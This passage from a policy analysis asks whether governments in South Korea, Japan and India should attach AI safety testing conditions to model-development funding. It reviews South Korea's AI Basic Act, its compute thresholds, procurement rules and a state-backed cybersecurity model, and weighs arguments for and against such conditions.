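Once a funder sets a standard, an outside test can show whether a developer meets it. If NEDO, for example, required a harmful-answer rate below 20 per cent on a named test, a university could rerun the test on the released weights and report any breach. None of the three programmes has published such a standard, so a rate of 43 per cent cannot show that SK Telecom broke a condition or that the ministry failed to enforce one.

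A good score also does not show that a funding condition worked, because the company may have done the safety work without public money, as KT's unfunded safety evaluation suggests. The ministry selected Naver and SK Telecom in the same contest, but on the Korean issues one company's model had a harmful rate four times the other's. Even if both models had come from the contest, a rule that applied equally to both companies could not explain the gap.

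Comparing a developer's models before and after a rule change would not isolate the rule's effect either. LG's score on its own test rose sharply between EXAONE 4.0 and its first contest model, but LG had also changed its training and built a much larger model, so the contest may not explain the rise. Nobody can observe the model LG would have built in the same months under a stricter call or with no contest.

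As a partial substitute, the ministry could test selected companies and rejected applicants on the same questions before and after introducing a safety condition, and see whether the selected companies improved more. However, it chose five of the 15 applicants partly for their technical strength, so the two groups differed from the start.

Japan could run a cleaner comparison because NEDO funds more projects at once. It could choose the next cycle's winners as usual, randomly assign a safety condition to half of them, and test every finished model on questions no developer had seen. With 16 projects, as in the fourth cycle, each group would have eight, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

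## Safety duties under AI law and in government purchasing

General law imposes few of the duties that a safety condition on funding would. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets a safety duty for the most powerful models, but the government said in January 2026 that no existing model met the criteria. Japan's AI law carries no fines, and India's AI guidelines are voluntary. Governments ask for more when they buy or commission AI for a known use. The Indian Navy, for example, wants its own foundation model red-teamed. That model will train on GPUs from the mission that asked other developers only for a section on ethics.

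### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Act has been in force since 22 January 2026 and applies to companies that develop and provide AI and to those that build AI into their products or services. Its duties fall into three groups.

| Duty | What triggers it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Generative or high-impact AI in a product or service | Tell users in advance; label AI-made content |
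| High-impact AI | Use in a listed area, with a possible serious effect on life, safety or basic rights | Risk management plan, explanation of results, user protection, human oversight, records |
| High-performance AI | Training with at least 10²⁶ operations, and two further tests of technology and risk | Find, assess and reduce risks over the model's life; monitor it; report to the science ministry |

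The transparency duty already covers the contest's models when a company offers them to the public. For example, users of Upstage's model on the web portal Daum must be told that they are dealing with AI. But a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice still complies if the service discloses that it is a chatbot.

The high-impact duties depend on how someone uses a model. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET's English translation, 2025) lists the areas they cover, which include health care, energy, hiring, loan assessment, school assessment and government decisions about the public. The duties therefore do not apply to a contest model when its developer publishes it, but begin when, for example, a lender uses it to decide who gets a loan.

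Even then the duty may not apply. The government interprets the category as fully automated systems and said in January that no domestic service yet qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Fully driverless vehicles could qualify later. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out another gap at a November 2026 seminar, ZDNet Korea reported. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loans could argue that the Act does not bind it because it provides loans, not AI. Kang said the wording allows this reading but did not claim it is correct. The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun.

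The third duty comes closest to a safety condition on model builders. According to Newsis's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026), it applies only to models that meet three tests: they were trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing), they use the most advanced technology, and they pose a risk of grave harm to basic rights. The ministry's guidelines set out how developers should identify foreseeable risks, respond to safety incidents and submit their results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* (2026). The ministry could ask every contest team to follow the same guidelines, whatever the size of its model.

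### How far the funded models are from the threshold

The ministry has lent each remaining contest team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026. Nvidia rates a B200 at roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. If a team ran all its borrowed chips at top speed for six months, or about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, the total would be:

1,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 1.6 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁵ operations

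That is less than half the threshold, and large training runs often reach only about a third of the chips' rated speed. At that rate, a team would need about 7,600 chips for six months to reach 10²⁶ operations. This is several times as many chips as the state lends, though the teams also have their own.

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's, as the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges. The ministry chose the higher figure after looking at American rules, including California's. A contest team that spent the full six months on one model, at a third of the rated speed, would do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cross the EU threshold but not South Korea's.

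The planned frontier programme could produce a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Seoul Shinmun reports that the ministry is considering a jointly owned company in which several firms would build one model with 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Even if those chips were no faster than B200s and ran at a third of their rated speed, they would reach that total in under five months. The ministry would then receive the safety results of a model that it had funded and the state partly owned, which is a reason to have someone else check them.

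### Penalties and pending changes

Companies that break the Act risk fines of up to 30 million won. Cooley lists the grounds as failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative when the law requires one, and disobeying the ministry's orders or inspectors. A developer that neglects the high-performance duty would first be ordered to correct the fault. Officials have put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious social harm such as a death or human-rights violation, according to the US International Trade Administration.

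Losing a place in the contest would cost a team far more than the maximum fine, because six months of the latest GPU support is worth about 40 billion won to each team, roughly 1,300 times as much. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety. That would hurt a company selling access to its model, but it would have little effect on an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

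Members of parliament have proposed stricter rules. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, without relying on the high-impact categories. Another bill would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. In November the presidential AI committee told ministries to amend existing laws before writing new ones, according to OhmyNews. The committee makes an exception for defence and national security, where it wants separate legislation. The Basic Act excludes AI used solely for those purposes.

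From April 2027, a legal amendment will require anyone who creates AI training data in a government project to share it through the state's AI Hub platform, Newspim reported when the cabinet approved the change in October. Developers can withhold data to protect trade secrets, privacy, copyright or national security. Parliament could likewise require government projects to publish safety results, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

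### The law in Japan and India

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes research and use. Companies that develop or use AI are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance. The law sets no compute threshold, requires no safety tests and imposes no fines. It covers GENIAC developers, like any other AI company in Japan, but they could ignore the government's guidance without a legal penalty. Other laws still apply, including those on personal information and copyright, but none requires a developer to check whether its model helps someone write malware.

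India's governance guidelines of November 2025 advise against a separate AI law for now and rely on voluntary measures and existing statutes. The strongest of these statutes for a model developer is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. A company that fails to take reasonable security measures to protect personal data can face a penalty of up to 250 crore rupees, more than seven times the mission's award to Fractal Analytics. The Act's rules, also issued in November 2025, gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of their duties.

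The Indian penalty shows that general law can sometimes be a bigger threat to a developer than losing a grant. But this Act protects only personal data, so a funded company that kept its training data secure but published a model that insulted lower-caste users would not have broken it.

### What governments ask for when they buy

The Navy's project runs through iDEX, the Indian defence ministry's innovation scheme for startups and other small firms. iDEX's *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model* describes a model that handles text, images, audio and sensor data, with versions for office computers, large GPU servers and small devices in the field. The winner must also deliver guardrails (controls that block unwanted requests or answers), an evaluation, red-teaming and tools for monitoring the model in use.

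The Navy is therefore commissioning safety work along with the model's architecture and training data. But the challenge sets no pass mark and does not require an outside tester, so a winner might satisfy the wording by red-teaming its own model. The later contract could be stricter. The Navy also plans to train its own staff to update and redeploy the model, and they would have to repeat the tests after each change.

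The winner will get its GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission, with the Navy's help in obtaining authorisation. The mission's call for proposals covers safety under ethics, whereas the Navy makes it part of the work the winner must deliver. The Navy knows who will use the model and what could go wrong, and it will bear the consequences of any failures. It will also own the code, data and weights, so nobody can publish them without its agreement.

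Japan's purchasing rules apply to ministries. Under a guideline the government approved on 12 June 2026, updating one from May 2025, each ministry's Chief AI Officer manages its generative AI systems from planning to operation. The officer works with the officials planning a proposed use to classify its risk. If the project looks high-risk, the officer must report it to an expert advisory board, along with measures to reduce the risk and a plan for quality assurance, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* (2026).

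A GENIAC developer might first encounter these rules when selling to the government. If a ministry wanted to use the developer's model to help decide welfare claims, officials would presumably ask for test results to support the quality assurance plan. The developer would not have needed those results to win the subsidy for training the model.

South Korea has moved faster on encouraging public purchases of AI than on checking them. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that public bodies have had to give AI products priority consideration since 21 July 2026. Under the draft rules that Shin & Kim summarised, a product qualifies if an industry association confirms that it uses AI or if the ministry adds it to a list. The summary mentions no safety test for either route.

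The country's Public Procurement Service is developing broader criteria, which the OECD says include performance, reliability, transparency and risk management. If the service awards points for risk management without setting a minimum score, a product could make up for a poor score with a low price or high performance, as teams in the contest can. One of the summer's bills is stricter and would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI.

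South Korea's AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), also calls on the science ministry to set up standing checks of Korean-built AI models by the end of 2026, and on the intelligence service to build a red-teaming system for the public sector by mid-2027, with private security companies and ethical hackers taking part. The model checks appear among measures against security threats, so they may cover tampering and data leaks more than harmful answers. The red-teaming system covers safety and privacy, but only where public bodies use AI.

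Purchasing rules do not apply to models that the government never buys, and a developer may have already published a model's weights by the time a ministry considers buying it.

### South Korea's cybersecurity model

The action plan also proposed a Korean language model for cybersecurity, to reduce dependence on foreign models and keep sensitive threat data inside the country. In September 2026, the ministry awarded the project to a consortium of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud, which it had removed from the main contest eight months earlier. The government will lend up to 256 B200 chips over ten months. The consortium plans to add 4,000 B200s from Naver Cloud and 256 older chips from LG, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

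The consortium will build two models, one specialising in defensive capabilities, based on Naver's HyperCLOVA X, and one in offensive capabilities, based on LG's EXAONE. Criminals as well as defenders could use the offensive model. The consortium will test both models in seven sectors, including energy, finance and defence.

Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* reported before the decision that the selection criteria gave 30 points for technical ability and experience, 30 for development goals and 40 for marketability and impact. Safety does not appear in any of these headings, and the ministry's stated reasons for choosing Naver Cloud were its partnerships, technology and strategy. The press accounts mention no limit on who may use the offensive model, no test for misuse and no rule on publishing its weights. The full call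 or the contract, which the ministry planned to sign in late September, may contain them.

The weight given to marketability could favour wide distribution. If the consortium released the offensive model under the permissive licence that LG chose for K-EXAONE 2.0, neither the ministry nor LG could stop an attacker from using it. A contract could prevent this by restricting the model to vetted defenders. The ministry could enforce the restriction because it will hand over the chips in stages until July 2027.

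The Basic Act probably would not fill the gap. If the consortium ran all its B200 chips at a third of their rated speed for ten months to train one model, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. It plans two models, so each would probably fall well short unless the ministry also counted the training of the models they build on. A government-backed model designed for offensive hacking could avoid the law's safety duty because its training used too few operations. Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state regulate such a model for the danger it poses, regardless of its size.

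### Ethics conditions in European research grants

The European Union attaches ethics terms to its research grants, and a safety condition could work the same way. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, has paid for language model projects such as TrustLLM. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions on AI, and those who plan to develop AI must explain how they will make it technically robust. If the answers raise serious concerns, independent experts review the project and can require further steps, such as appointing an ethics adviser or reporting on a particular risk. These steps become obligations in the grant agreement, and the European Commission can reduce or end the grant if the recipient ignores them.

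Horizon Europe does not set one safety test or pass mark for every language model, so whether a team must red-team its model depends on the reviewers. This lets reviewers fit the duty to the project. For example, they could ask a team building a medical chatbot to report on wrong dosages, and ask nothing similar of a team building a translation tool. NEDO could do the same when it reviews research plans before awarding grants.

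### The arguments for conditions

Most people who debate these questions are thinking of general AI regulation, not grant terms, but their arguments are also relevant to funding.

The argument from public money is that taxpayers who help fund a model can expect something in return. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's call for accountability in India is one version of this argument, and South Korea's rule on sharing training data follows similar reasoning. An opponent could reply that the public already gets homegrown models and, in India, a permanent licence to use them, though that licence is worth less if the ministry holding it must pay to find out whether the model is safe.

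Open weights give a stronger reason for safety conditions on funding, because general law works mainly through orders and fines after something has gone wrong. But openness also helps safety. University researchers could do much of their testing of Korean models because developers had published the weights. A short test before release would preserve those benefits. The researchers' results also came too late to keep the weakest models private.

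Chae and colleagues' warning about untested confidence also applies to buyers, who may trust an official title such as "K-AI company". The ministry could address this more easily by stating that its evaluation does not certify safety. The disclaimer would be honest but awkward for a government that wants hospitals and tax offices to adopt the models.

At a government seminar in October 2026, Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said that legal categories such as high-impact AI and compute thresholds could not adequately manage the risks of frontier models, according to iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026). A grant agreement could respond to these risks sooner than a statute, since the ministry negotiates criteria with the teams before each round.

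### The arguments against conditions

Korean officials and companies most often object that safety requirements would slow AI development. Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of Upstage, told the same seminar that slowing down at home would lock in the gap with foreign companies. He wants South Korea to develop AI capable of improving itself first and then consider safeguards in line with global trends. Upstage is one of the three teams receiving the ministry's GPUs, so it has a direct interest in the outcome. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has also argued against slowing development, although he wants stronger safety measures as well.

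Testing need not slow training much, since LG ran its own tests while working to the contest's deadline. A month of outside testing would take more time, which is a reason to reserve it for the most capable models.

Cost is a stronger objection to safety duties for projects with small awards, such as Tech Mahindra's in India. The funder could scale the duty to the size of the award or pay for the test. South Korea's law provides for state support for safety verification and certification (Article 30; Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), and the ministry has said it plans to help companies with the cost.

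A third objection is that the funded models are too far behind the frontier to be dangerous. Anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download a stronger foreign model, so a weaker Korean or Indian one adds little risk. This argument is persuasive for dangerous capabilities in most of the projects, and it supports checking those capabilities lightly. It does not apply to harmful answers in Korean or Odia, because a homegrown model may reach people who would never use the foreign one. It also fails for the offensive cybersecurity model, which the consortium is building to be good at cyberattacks.

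In January, industry representatives made a related point about the Basic Act, telling ZDNet Korea that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is not necessarily dangerous to society. They were asking for a better test of risk, but by the same reasoning a smaller model is not necessarily safe. A funding condition could use the model's purpose and test results instead of its size.

The last objection is that the Act duplicates other rules. In the draft decree, the ministry said it wanted to minimise overlapping rules, and a company that has met similar duties under another law is treated as having met those of the Basic Act. The American think tank ITIF calls the Act's regulatory triggers blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), and argues in the Korean edition that compute thresholds and reporting duties are more likely to add paperwork than to make companies accountable.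 Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, wants the government to assess the social and economic effects of a new rule before legislating.

The ministry could apply its own principle and accept a safety report filed under the Act as proof that a team has met its grant terms. There is little duplication at present, because the Act's safety duty probably applies to none of the contest's models. ITIF's complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, and it would be fair if a condition asked only for a safety plan. Requiring developers to pass a test that others can repeat would hold them to a result. Jeong's advice is easier to follow in a funding programme than in a law, because the ministry could try a condition for one six-month round and drop it if the costs were too high.
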